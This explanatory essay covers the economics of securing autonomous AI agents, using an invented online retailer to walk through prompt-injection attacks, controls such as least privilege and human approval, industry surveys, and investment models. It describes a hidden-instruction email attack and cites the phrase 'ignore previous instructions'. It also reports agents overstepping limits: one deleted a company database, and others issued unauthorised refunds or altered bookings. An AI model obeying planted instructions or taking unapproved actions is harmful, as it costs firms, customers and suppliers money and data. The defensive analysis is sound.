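# Why firms under-invest in securing autonomous AI agents when rivals are adopting them

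## What does securing an autonomous agent involve, and what would count as spending too little?

An autonomous agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools, accounts or software with little human review. It is built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which takes in text and produces text. Developers add tools the model can call, data it can read, a memory, and code that turns its output into actions. An agent handling a customer complaint can look up the order, refund the money and send a reply, whereas a chatbot only drafts the reply.

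Securing an agent mostly means limiting the damage it can do if something goes wrong, because nobody can yet guarantee that it won't. The controls cost money, take staff time, and remove some of the convenience that made the firm want the agent. Whether firms spend enough on them is therefore partly an economic question.

### One agent and what it can reach

Larkfield, an invented firm, sells garden furniture online and uses an agent to handle its customer-service inbox. Each incoming email triggers the agent, which reads the message, finds the order in the sales records, replies and, if a refund looks due, pays it from the firm's account. This is an ordinary setup. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. In six of the business products, including Microsoft Copilot Studio, agents can start on an event such as a new email and finish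 the task with no human involved.

To do its job, the agent needs access to the whole mailbox, including messages from suppliers, to the sales database with its names and addresses, and to the payment account. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, calls this "authority exposure", which covers the data a system can read, the workflows it reaches and the actions the firm has delegated to it. In Choi's economic model, a more capable system does more damage after a break-in only if the firm has also given it more authority, such as access to the payment account.

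### How an email becomes a loss

Suppose someone emails Larkfield about a broken chair. Below the complaint, in white text on a white background, the sender tells any software that reads the email to refund five other orders to a new card and forward the last hundred customer messages to an outside address. A clerk would never see this text, but the agent receives it in the same stream as Larkfield's own instructions and may follow it. This is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads so that it acts for the attacker.

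Making a model ignore instructions planted in the text it reads is hard. David C of the UK National Cyber Security Centre explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, and nothing in the machinery marks some of that text as instructions and the rest as data. SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form, looks similar, but programmers fixed it by keeping commands and data apart so that the database could never run what a visitor had typed. David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Developers can make an attack less likely to work by training a model to favour its operator's instructions or by labelling outside text as data. Filtering for known phrases is a weaker defence, since an attacker can keep rewording the message.

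Criminals already use prompt injection. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails written to manipulate AI assistants as well as the people reading them. OWASP (2025), a non-profit group that ranks software risks, lists the hijacking of an agent's goal first among its ten agent risks. Its example is EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data.

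An agent can also do harm without an attacker. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, discussed an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user beyond the permitted window and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not undo it. *AI agents behaving badly*, from the British accountancy body ICAEW, describes a coding agent that deleted the company database of PocketOS, a car-rental software firm, in nine seconds. Todd's *AI Failures Happen When No One is Looking* retells a CNBC report of the case closest to Larkfield's. A customer-service agent approved a refund outside company policy, the customer left a good review, and the agent went on approving refunds for weeks before anyone noticed.

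### What each control does

**Least privilege** means giving an agent only the access its task needs. Larkfield could limit its agent to the customer-service folder of the mailbox, let it look up only one order at a time, and set the payment system to send refunds only to the original card and only up to the price paid. The hidden lines in the chair email might still steer the model, but the payment system would reject a refund to the new card.

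The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies co-wrote, describes a scenario in which a firm lacks this control. To reduce friction, the firm gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all the agent's rights. The attacker can then alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because every action came from a trusted agent.

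David C takes a stricter version of the rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which says that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Larkfield's current agent breaks this rule because it reads strangers' email and can issue refunds. Larkfield could rebuild it so that the model reads the email and fills in a short form with an order number and a reason. Ordinary code, which the wording of an email can't manipulate, would then check the form against the sales records and pay or refuse. An attacker could still lie on the form, but so could any dishonest customer before the agent arrived. The rebuild would take engineering time and the new agent would handle fewer unusual cases, which are roughly the drawbacks of least privilege everywhere.

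**Isolation** puts barriers between an agent and neighbouring systems. In a hypothetical example from the same guidance, an attacker uses a compromised third-party scheduling component in a support-ticket agent to reach the agents that handle billing and refunds, because the firm has put no barrier around the first agent. Isolation also includes running an agent's code in a sandbox, a sealed environment where mistakes can't affect other systems, and preventing the agent from editing its own logs.

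**Human approval** means that a person must confirm an action before the agent takes it. Larkfield might have a clerk confirm each refund above $200. The agencies want approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse, and they want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions those are. The firm has to pay for the clerk's time, and a clerk who confirms three hundred refunds a day may stop reading them.

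**Logging** records what the agent read, which tools it called and what it paid. A log helps prevent harm only if a person or software monitors it, but monitoring can stop wrongful refunds within an afternoon instead of weeks. David C adds that attackers usually have to refine an attack over several attempts, so a run of failed tool calls can reveal an attack early. However, agents produce very long and repetitive logs, so finding the important entries takes work.

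**Testing** means attacking the agent to find holes before a criminal does, ideally in a sandbox and again after each change. It cannot show that no holes remain. The agencies acknowledge that current test methods can give different results after small changes in wording and only partly reproduce real conditions. Because any control can fail, including testing, they recommend overlapping controls so that one failure does not compromise the whole system.

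### Who can apply which control

Six parties have a stake in Larkfield's agent, and they differ a good deal in what they can do about it.

| Party | Its part in the example | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Trains and serves the language model | Train the model to resist injected instructions; test it |
| Agent developer | Builds and sells the agent product | Build in permission settings, approval steps, sandboxing and logs; test the whole agent |
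| Deployer | Larkfield | Choose the accounts and limits; assign staff to approve actions and read logs; test its own set-up |
| Deployer's customers | Their details are in the sales records | Almost nothing, short of shopping elsewhere |
| Outsiders | Suppliers and others who may receive fraudulent email from Larkfield's mailbox | Nothing inside Larkfield's systems |
| Insurer | Covers part of Larkfield's loss for a premium | Set the premium by the firm's practices; advise |

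The insurer's row follows Anderson and Moore's 2006 review, *The Economics of Information Security*, which adds that insurers who collect claims over the years build up the data they need to price the risk properly.

In practice the upper rows of the table overlap, and some things can be left uncovered. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on a business platform as a joint product of the platform and its customer, with neither fully controlling or seeing what the other contributed. The platform cannot foresee every use, and the customer cannot inspect the model. Platforms for building agents generally offer guardrails as optional modules that the customer must set up. Larkfield therefore decides which keys to hand over and what limits to put on them, the choices that most affect the size of a loss, with limited knowledge of how easily the model can be fooled.

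### What "too little" means

A firm spends too little on controls when one more dollar would reduce its expected loss by more than a dollar. Expected loss is the cost of an incident multiplied by its probability, and spending includes staff time and lost convenience as well as invoices. Zero breaches is the wrong target, because Larkfield could reach it by switching the agent off.

The following figures are invented. With no controls, Larkfield's agent has a 20% chance each year of causing one serious incident. The incident would cost Larkfield $800,000 in stolen refunds, repairs and lost business. Customers whose details leak and suppliers who pay false invoices sent from Larkfield's real address would lose another $1,000,000 between them. Spending on controls lowers the chance to 20% divided by one plus the number of $10,000s spent, so each additional $10,000 lowers it by less than the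 one before. The example keeps the size of the incident fixed for simplicity, although in reality least privilege works largely by reducing it.

| Yearly spending on controls | Chance of an incident | Loss the last $10,000 averts for Larkfield | Loss the last $10,000 averts for everyone, Larkfield included |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20% | – | – |
| $10,000 | 10% | $80,000 | $180,000 |
| $20,000 | 6.7% | $26,700 | $60,000 |
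| $30,000 | 5% | $13,300 | $30,000 |
| $40,000 | 4% | $8,000 | $18,000 |
| $50,000 | 3.3% | $5,300 | $12,000 |
| $60,000 | 2.9% | $3,800 | $8,600 |

If Larkfield counts only the losses it bears itself, it should stop at $30,000, because the next $10,000 would save it only $8,000. This is its private optimum. The social optimum, which counts everyone's losses, is $50,000. Even at that level, a 3.3% chance of a serious incident remains each year, and removing it would cost more than it would save.

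"Too little" can therefore mean two things. If Larkfield spends $10,000, it is making a mistake that loses it money even counting only its own costs, and better information or a competent adviser could correct that. If it spends $30,000, it has made no mistake, but it is still $20,000 short of what would be best for everyone. Advice won't change this, because Larkfield would lose money by spending more. The cause is an externality, a cost that a firm's choice puts on others and that the firm does not pay. Anderson and Moore compare insecure machines on a network to air pollution.

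It can be hard to tell whether low spending is a mistake or a response to incentives. In *Economics and Internet Security*, Moore and Anderson (2011) discuss a model in which a defender who does not know which weak point attackers will try first can rationally protect little at the start, wait for an attack and then fix whatever failed. They judge that such uncertainty can explain under-investment as powerfully as externalities do. A firm new to agents is in much the same position, so its low spending may be rational.

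### Where the incentive argument comes from

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as a lack of technology does, and that problems arise wherever the party who could protect a system is not the one who suffers when it fails. Until about 2000, most specialists had seen insecurity as a technical problem that better firewalls, access controls and mathematical proofs would solve.

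Anderson opened with fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so the banks grew careless and epidemics of fraud followed. Economists call this moral hazard: taking less care because someone else will pay for the loss. Anderson also cited the economist Hal Varian's observation that computer owners might happily pay $100 for software to protect their own machines but hardly $1 to stop those machines from being used against Amazon or Microsoft. The third economic idea in the paper was adverse selection, in which worse products or risks crowd into a market because the other side cannot tell them from better ones, as in George Akerlof's model of used cars and "lemons".

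In *Security Economics*, Anderson (2012) credits Varian with the moral-hazard explanation of the British banks and recalls that the conference talk in December 2001 drew about 17 listeners. In June 2002, Anderson and Varian held the first Workshop on the Economics of Information Security, which brought together previously scattered observations.

The amount a firm spends on security doesn't by itself show how well it is protected, which makes it harder to say what counts as too little. In the cash-machine case, the American banks spent less on security than the European ones, but they spent it more effectively and had less fraud. Larkfield could likewise spend its whole $30,000 on a filter that blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions" and be worse protected than a rival that spent a tenth as much on capping refunds.

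## Do firms in fact spend too little on securing their agents?

Many firms probably spend too little on securing their agents, though nobody has proved it. A proof would need figures on what firms spend and on the losses this spending prevents, and nobody seems to have published any. Researchers have instead surveyed managers about which controls they have and what has gone wrong so far. Companies that sell such controls paid for many of these surveys.

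### What managers report about their controls

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry association, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Baron (2026) reports in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* that 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks need. Only 22% applied their access rules to agents "very consistently", although another 32% did so "mostly". A third did not know how often their firm replaced the passwords and keys its agents use. Aembit, which sells software for managing agents' access, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

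The 74% is the share of respondents who agreed with a general statement, most of them only "somewhat", and not the share of firms with over-privileged agents. A survey later in the year got almost the opposite answer. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, questioned 202 technology and security leaders for the security company Cequence. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, yet only 32.7% gave agents least privilege. People seem to agree readily with broad statements in either direction, so the answers about specific practices (the 22% and the 32.7%) deserve more weight.

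*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers that shows the same drop from broad to narrow questions. Of these, 84% claimed they could see how AI systems access their data, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. Some 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. When asked for their two main controls, only a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, which made it the least popular option. Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, says firms put off writing such a definition because it is hard to write and nobody wants to disrupt a useful workflow.

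In the same survey, 70% let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Removing the approval step is much of the reason for buying an agent, so this figure doesn't by itself show carelessness. Larkfield would be among the 70% if it let its agent refund customers without a clerk's approval, even if the payment system capped every refund and paid only to the original card. Baron found that 53% of firms still require human review for high-impact or sensitive actions, and 59% restrict such actions by policy.

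The people who approve agent deployments are seldom responsible for security. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that in the EMA survey, chief information or technology officers approved 54.5% of agent deployments, while security chiefs had that authority in 15.8% of organisations. This could lead to weak security controls if the approver's success depends on getting agents into use, though the survey did not test that.

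### How often agents cause trouble

Three more surveys from 2026 asked about incidents. The Cloud Security Alliance ran two of them, one for Token Security and one for Zenity. *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (Salivio, 2026) reports the results of the first, which had 418 respondents. The Alliance published the results of the second in *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026). Economist Enterprise ran the third survey with support from Rubrik, questioning more than 800 business decision-makers, and the Australian news agency AAP reported the findings. All three sponsors sell security products.

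| Source | Security company involved | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | Zenity | A security incident involving an agent | 47% |
| Mascellino | Cequence | Agents acting outside their intended scope | 65% |
| Salivio | Token Security | At least one agent-related incident in a year | 65% |
| Zorz | Illumio (comments on the results) | An AI-related security issue or warning sign in a year | about 75% |
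| AAP | Rubrik | A disruptive agent-related incident | 98% |

Some of this spread comes from definitions, since warning signs are far more common than security incidents. Some comes from the choice of respondents, because everyone in the Rubrik-backed survey already ran agents in live use. The EMA survey's figure was 65%, but 29% of firms reported a measurable effect on the organisation.

Even an accurate incident rate would not show whether firms spend too little. When Larkfield spends the socially optimal $50,000 a year, its agent still has a 3.3% chance of a serious incident. Many of the firms in the EMA survey run dozens of agents. A firm with 30 agents, each as well protected as Larkfield's, would have about a 64% chance of at least one serious incident a year if the incidents were independent. It would probably answer "yes" in these surveys even though it was spending the right amount.

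### What IBM's breach reports add

The best-known figures come from an annual study by the Ponemon Institute, a research company. IBM sponsors, analyses and publishes the study. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at a record $4.99 million. Ponemon studied 602 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), about one in five reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 92% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. The share was 97% in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), but only 13% of 600 organisations had had such a breach, so the 97% amounts to about 76 firms.

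These breaches need not involve agents. In the 2025 edition, 24% of the firms with an AI incident reported model inversion, in which an attacker works out a model's training data from its answers, and 17% reported prompt injection.

A larger problem is that every firm in the sample had a breach. If access controls for AI were useless and 92% of all firms lacked them, about 92% of breached firms would lack them too. To tell whether the controls help, researchers would need to know how common they are among firms that had no AI incident.

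IBM's 2026 article reports that 40% of organisations in the study used access controls on their AI models and data. The law-firm blog Alston Privacy gives the exact share of organisations with AI incidents as 21%. If all these percentages refer to the same 602 firms, about 241 had controls, and 10 of them (4%) had an AI breach. Of the 361 without controls, 116 (32%) did. Taken at face value, firms without controls were eight times as likely to have an AI breach.

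That ratio is too large to trust. One question was about using access controls and the other was about lacking "proper" ones, and a manager whose AI system has just been breached will be inclined to say that its controls were not proper. If 30 of the 116 firms did have controls and only judged them inadequate after a breach, the comparison would be 17% against 24%, a much smaller difference. Firms that control access to AI may also be more careful in general, in which case other precautions would explain some of even that difference.

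Ponemon's sampling has drawn criticism for years. Shostack + Friends Blog's *A critique of Ponemon Institute methodology for "churn"* (2011) objected that an early edition used 126 organisations selected from the hundreds that had suffered a breach. When researchers at Verizon used 191 insurance claims to dispute the cost estimates, Ponemon Institute (2015) replied that claims leave out indirect costs such as lost customers, but conceded that its own data did not come from "a scientific sample". The 2025 report also acknowledges that margins of error cannot be calculated, that nobody checked whether firms that declined to take part were different, and that IBM believes the sample leans towards firms with more mature security programmes. If so, controls may be even rarer at other firms.

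The cost figures need similar care. The study leaves out very small and very large breaches, and in 2025 it covered only those of 2,960 to 113,620 records. Richard Anderson, in *New Study Casts Doubt on Data Breach Cost Estimates*, reports that the economist Sasha Romanosky put the typical cost closer to $200,000. It is also unclear whether AI makes a breach more expensive. Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*, reports that incidents involving AI cost $5.33 million on average in 2026, compared with $4.70 million for others. A year earlier, breaches that targeted a firm's AI cost $4.46 million, almost the same as the overall average of $4.44 million.

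### What the British government found

Official data don't come from sponsors with something to sell. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office commission a yearly survey of businesses, whether or not they have had a breach. For DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the research company Ipsos questioned 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025 and asked about the risks of AI for the first time.

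Some 21% of businesses had adopted AI tools, and another 10% were adopting or considering them. Of this group, 24% had security practices for AI, 38% planned to introduce them within a year and 31% had no plans to. The 24% understates the share of AI users with such practices, because the group includes firms that had not yet adopted AI. But even if every firm with such practices had already adopted AI, they would make up only about 35% of adopters. That is close to the EMA figure for least privilege, although the British question covers all kinds of AI and many of these firms probably use only a chatbot.

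Weak security controls are also common outside AI. Only 47% of British businesses use two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), and 34% have a policy of installing security updates within 14 days. Part of what the agent surveys found may therefore be firms' ordinary neglect of security, extended to a new kind of software.

Whether this counts as neglect depends on the losses, and DSIT's figures are far lower than IBM's. Among businesses that had a breach or attack, the median reported cost of the most disruptive one was £0. Only the worst 5% of cases cost £4,000 or more, or £10,000 or more among medium and large businesses. The studies cover different incidents, since DSIT includes phishing emails that fooled nobody, while IBM counts only breaches that exposed thousands of records. DSIT also warns that rare, very expensive incidents are hard to capture in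 a survey of this size.

The difference matters because the basic controls are fairly cheap. Baron asked how long it takes to set up and maintain authentication and credentials for a typical agent, and most of those who could give an estimate said ten days or less. At an assumed $1,000 a day, ten days' work would cost $10,000. That is the first step in Larkfield's table, which averts $80,000 of expected loss. Skipping the work would be a mistake for a firm facing losses on that scale, but a small firm whose agent only answers questions about opening hours might never earn the money back.

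### Firms that hold back

A firm can also protect itself by using agents less. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed implementation because of possible errors and malfunctions. *Security chiefs hit brakes on risky agentic AI roll-out* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 250 senior security professionals, in which 98% said that security and data concerns had slowed agent projects, added review steps or narrowed their scope. For most of them the effect was moderate, and 21% reported significant delays or reduced scope.

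Like the evidence for careless adoption, this evidence comes from a source with a commercial interest in the result. Apono, which published the survey of security professionals, sells tools for managing access, so it benefits whether poor access controls are found to delay profitable projects or to cause breaches.

Still, other evidence supports the claim that firms are holding back. Mascellino reports that firms in the EMA survey had ended or indefinitely paused 30% of their agent pilots, and that security was a major factor in nearly half of the stalled projects. But many left the agents' credentials and production access in place, so stopping the project did not remove the risk. In DSIT's interviews, one small utilities or production firm ran only a restricted chatbot on its website and called its adoption of AI "a slow burn process".

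Large companies also say that they put control ahead of speed. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports on a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with over $500 million in revenue. Governance, access controls and responsible use ranked among the highest priorities for 45% of them, while 26% named the fastest possible deployment. Security, privacy and governance was also the most common area of heavy AI investment, at 47%. Yet 87% wanted a better way to approve, monitor and control AI, so either the spending has not yet produced working controls or it is too low.

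Holding back on what an agent is allowed to do should count as security spending. If Larkfield lets its agent draft refunds for six months but keeps a clerk to pay them, it gives up part of the saving it expected from the agent. That lost saving doesn't appear on any security invoice, and a survey that asks only about technical controls would miss it. Some firms with few controls may therefore be spending a good deal on security by delaying. This doesn't apply to firms that have already given agents broad access, which are the ones most at risk.

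Spending may be about to rise. In May 2026, Ponemon surveyed the organisations in its 2026 study again, and 456 replied. According to IBM's press release on breach costs in the Benelux countries (2026), 85% planned to increase security spending after learning what the most advanced AI models can do in cyberattacks. They may have concluded that they had spent too little, or they may be responding sensibly to a threat that has grown. The planned increase also fits the wait-and-see defence that Moore and Anderson discuss.

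### The measurement that would settle it

Whether firms spend too little depends on how much loss an extra dollar of spending prevents, and IBM's 2025 report comes closest to measuring that. Breaches cost firms with identity and access management $189,838 less than the average, and firms with AI governance policies $147,097 less. But IBM looked at each factor in isolation, and firms that have one tend to have others. The differences for the 21 cost-reducing factors it lists add up to about $3.8 million, most of the cost of an average breach, so they can't all be separate savings. The figures also leave out what each measure costs, and they can't show how many breaches it prevents because every firm in the study had a breach.

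A better study would compare firms of similar size, with similar agents, that spend different amounts on security. Suppose that 1,000 firms like Larkfield spend $30,000 a year each and another 1,000 spend $40,000. The first group would expect 50 serious incidents and the second 40. The second group would have spent $10 million more and avoided $8 million of its own losses, or $18 million including losses to customers and suppliers. The first group would therefore be spending the right amount for its own interests, but too little once the losses to customers and suppliers are counted.

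Such a study would have to be large. A difference between 50 and 40 incidents could easily be luck, and each group would need about 6,700 firms to meet the usual statistical standard of an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Larger spending mistakes could be detected with fewer firms. Comparing firms that spend $10,000 with firms that spend $20,000 would take about 1,100 in each group, because the chance of an incident falls from 10% to 6.7%. Most of the surveys of agent controls had between 200 and 1,100 respondents, and none recorded both spending and losses.

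A large sample alone would not be enough, because firms that choose to spend more may also be more careful in other ways, or may spend more because their agents are riskier. An agent developer could avoid this problem by turning on a control, such as a refund cap, for a randomly chosen half of the firms that use its agents and comparing the two groups' losses a year later. It would also have to ask those firms' customers and suppliers what they had lost, because the firms' own accounts would not include those losses.

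## How much would a firm spend if it counted only its own losses?

Under common assumptions, a firm that counts only its own losses would limit its security spending to well under half of the loss it expects from breaches, and would accept a real chance of a breach. It would also consider that risk when deciding how widely to use agents. Security controls can be expensive, partly because they make agents less useful.

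### The Gordon–Loeb model

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) sets out the standard model of this decision. A firm has something to protect, such as a customer list. If it spends nothing extra on security, the chance of a breach is v. A breach costs the firm L, so its expected loss is vL. (In the original, L also allows for the chance that nobody attacks. Larkfield's figures assume that somebody always does.) Spending z lowers the chance of a breach to S(z), and the firm chooses z to minimize its expected total cost, S(z) × L + z. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar lowers the chance by less than the one before and that no amount of money brings it to zero.

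Larkfield's inbox agent already follows the simplest of their formulas:

S(z) = v / (1 + z/k)

Here k is the spending that halves the chance of a breach. For the inbox agent, v was 20% and k was $10,000. At spending z, one more dollar cuts the expected loss by vL/k divided by (1 + z/k)². The firm should stop when that equals one dollar, which gives

z = √(k × vL) − k

With L at $800,000, vL is $160,000, the square root is $40,000, and Larkfield's private optimum is to spend $30,000. If vL is no larger than k, the firm should spend nothing, because even the first dollar would save it less than a dollar.

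The best amount to spend is (√x − 1)/x of the expected loss, where x is vL/k. This share peaks at 25%, when x is 4. When x is large, controls work so well that the firm needs to spend only a small share of the expected loss, and when x is small, they are hardly worth buying. Gordon and Loeb also allow for controls that reduce risk faster as spending rises, by raising 1 + z/k to a power. The peak share is 30% for a power of 2 and approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as the power grows.

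In the second formula, each dollar removes a fixed fraction c of the remaining risk, so the best amount to spend is ln(c × vL)/c. As a share of the expected loss vL, this is ln(y)/y, where y is c × vL, and it peaks at 1/e. Under both formulas, the firm should never spend more than 1/e of its expected loss, or about 37%.

Under the second formula, the fraction c shrinks towards zero as v approaches 100%, so securing a very exposed system can be as poor an investment as securing a very safe one. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, with L at $400,000, the firm should spend nothing if v is below about 10% or above about 70%. An agent that attackers can nearly always fool may be one of these very exposed systems. Another filter for suspicious phrases would barely lower the odds of a successful attack, and the firm would do better to remove the agent's access to the payment account, which lowers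 L instead.

### Larkfield adds more agents

Suppose Larkfield keeps its inbox agent and adds agents in purchasing, stock control and payroll. With no controls, the chance of a serious breach in a year is now 50%, and a breach would cost Larkfield itself $4 million. There is also more to control, so halving the chance takes $100,000 instead of $10,000. If Larkfield spends z dollars on controls, the chance of a breach is 0.5/(1 + z/100,000).

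| Yearly spending on controls | Chance of a breach | Larkfield's expected loss | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| $100,000 | 25% | $1,000,000 | $1,100,000 |
| $200,000 | 17% | $667,000 | $867,000 |
| $347,000 | 11% | $447,000 | $794,000 |
| $500,000 | 8% | $333,000 | $833,000 |
| $736,000 (the 37% limit) | 6% | $239,000 | $975,000 |

The formula gives √(100,000 × 2,000,000) − 100,000, or about $347,000, which is 17% of the expected loss. Spending that much leaves an 11% chance of a breach each year. If Larkfield spent up to the 37% limit instead, it would waste about $180,000 a year.

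Larkfield would have to guess these numbers, and Gordon and Loeb concede that there is no simple way to find them. But a wrong guess may cost the firm little. If Larkfield believes that the chance of a breach without controls is 25% when it is really 50%, it will spend $216,000, and its total cost will be only $54,000, or 7%, higher than if it had guessed correctly. The chance of a breach, however, will be 16% instead of 11%, which raises the risk to customers and suppliers, whose losses the firm isn't counting, by over 40%.

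### Where the 37% rule fails

Gordon and Loeb proved the limit for their two formulas but left open whether it held for every formula that met their assumptions. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson showed that it doesn't, by finding cases that meet all the assumptions and in which the firm should spend almost 50% of its expected loss. The paper credits Kjell Hausken with the first counterexamples, but those dropped some of the assumptions.

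Willemson starts with a threat that the firm can remove completely by spending b. If the firm spends z, the chance of a breach is v(1 − z/b)ⁿ until z reaches b, and zero after that, where v is the chance with no spending. As n falls towards 2, the best spending rises towards 50% of the expected loss. The example fits Gordon and Loeb's assumptions if the end of the curve is changed slightly so that the chance never quite reaches zero. If Willemson also drops a technical requirement about the curve's smoothness, n can fall towards 1 and the share can approach 100%, because each dollar then removes about as much risk as the last and the firm may as well remove the threat completely.

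The rule still covers many cases. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes how the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended it to a large set of formulas. According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), it holds whenever the breach function is "log-convex" in spending, meaning that each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

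Some agent controls probably don't meet that condition. For example, rebuilding an agent so that the model only fills in a form and ordinary code pays the refund gives almost no protection until the rebuild is finished. Suppose that only a $1.5 million rebuild would help Larkfield, and that it would end the threat for the year. Larkfield should pay for it, even though the cost is 75% of its expected loss. So a regulator or a board can't use the 37% figure to show that a firm is overspending on securing its agents.

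Gordon and Loeb acknowledge other limits. In their model, the attacker doesn't react to the defences and the firm is indifferent to risk. They leave out losses to outsiders and conflicts between senior managers and the security chief. Those conflicts could matter here, because security chiefs seldom have the authority to approve AI agents.

### Choosing agents and defences together

In the Gordon–Loeb model, the firm takes its systems as given. Choi lets the firm decide how widely to use AI at the same time as it decides how much to defend it. Deployment is a and defence is d. The capability of the AI is θ, the severity of losses after a breach is λ, and the firm's readiness to use AI well (through better-organised work, for example) is μ. All of these are index numbers, not dollars. The firm's profit is

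(θ + μ)a − a²/2 − [a/(a + d)] × λaθ − d

The first two terms are the value of the AI minus the growing cost of integrating it into the business. The fraction a/(a + d) is the probability of a breach, which rises with deployment, a, and falls with defence, d. A breach costs the firm λaθ, so the loss is larger when the firm uses more AI or more capable AI.

For any given deployment, one more unit of defence reduces the expected loss by λθa²/(a + d)². Setting this equal to 1, the cost of that unit, gives a + d = a√(λθ), and therefore

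d = a(√(λθ) − 1)

When λθ is 1 or less, the first unit of defence saves no more than it costs, so the firm buys none. Choi points out that a breach of the whole firm still isn't certain, because the firm keeps its ordinary security even though it adds nothing for the AI.

Substituting the best defence into the profit formula gives the best deployment, a = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ), whenever λθ is above 1. More capable AI raises both the first term and the last, which subtracts the combined cost of defence and remaining losses. With μ and λ both at 2, the last term grows faster at first. Raising θ from 1 to 2 therefore cuts deployment from 1.17 to 1.00 even though the AI has become more useful, a result Choi calls the deployment paradox.

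| Capability θ | Deployment if there were no risk | Deployment with risk | Defence | Deployment if authority stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.17 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.17 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 1.10 | 1.60 | 3.17 |
| 4 | 6.00 | 1.34 | 2.46 | 4.17 |

Deployment starts to recover once θ passes λ, but profit takes longer to return to its earlier level. A firm that already has a system with θ at 1 would lose money by replacing it with one whose θ is below about 3.3, so it would keep the older system. However, the firm in Choi's model has no rivals, and competition might push it to upgrade anyway.

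The paradox arises only when λ is above 1. Choi sets λ by comparing IBM's average breach costs for different industries, which puts healthcare at 2.00 and retail at 0.71. A retailer like Larkfield would therefore use more AI as the technology improved. If θ were 1, it would also spend nothing on defending that AI, because λθ would be only 0.71. Choi offers these values as illustrations, and the point at which defence becomes worthwhile depends on how the model scales benefits and losses, so the result doesn't show that real retailers should leave their agents undefended.

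A firm could also escape the paradox by lowering λ, for instance by separating its databases so that a break-in can't spread. Choi assumes that each further step of this reorganisation costs more than the last. Suppose θ is 1 and lowering λ by some amount costs twice the square of that amount. A firm that counts only its own losses and starts with λ at 2 would then lower it to about 1.74 and stop, because going further would cost more than it gained. Choi uses the term "rational security debt" for the remaining weakness, which the firm knows about and could fix.

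### Do more capable agents get more authority?

The paradox depends on Choi's assumption that firms give more capable AI more authority, which makes a breach worse. If the firm upgrades the model but leaves its permissions unchanged, deployment rises from 1.17 to 2.17 and the paradox disappears, as the last column of the table shows.

Choi says the assumption describes firms with weak controls and is not a law, and that no existing dataset records how authority changes with capability. There are reasons to think the assumption often holds. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents are valuable because they can work flexibly, which tempts developers to give them many tools and credentials at the start. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose a tool with more privilege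 than they needed in over 30% of cases.

By contrast, *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that firms can give an agent separate permissions for every task. Firms gave human staff permissions by role because nobody could set them task by task. An agent receives its task as text, and software can work out the permissions from that text when the firm assigns the work. However clever the agent is, it can't misuse a credential it never received. But *Authorization Architectures* warns that a task's boundaries can be unclear and that an attacker's text may lead the system to request more access than the task needs. I expect the assumption to weaken as these tools mature, but many firms don't have them yet.

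### What restricting an agent costs

In both models, the reader has to supply the price of security. For Larkfield, that price is k, the amount of spending that halves the chance of a breach.

| Cost of halving the chance of a breach | Larkfield's best spending | Chance of a breach that remains |
|---|---|---|
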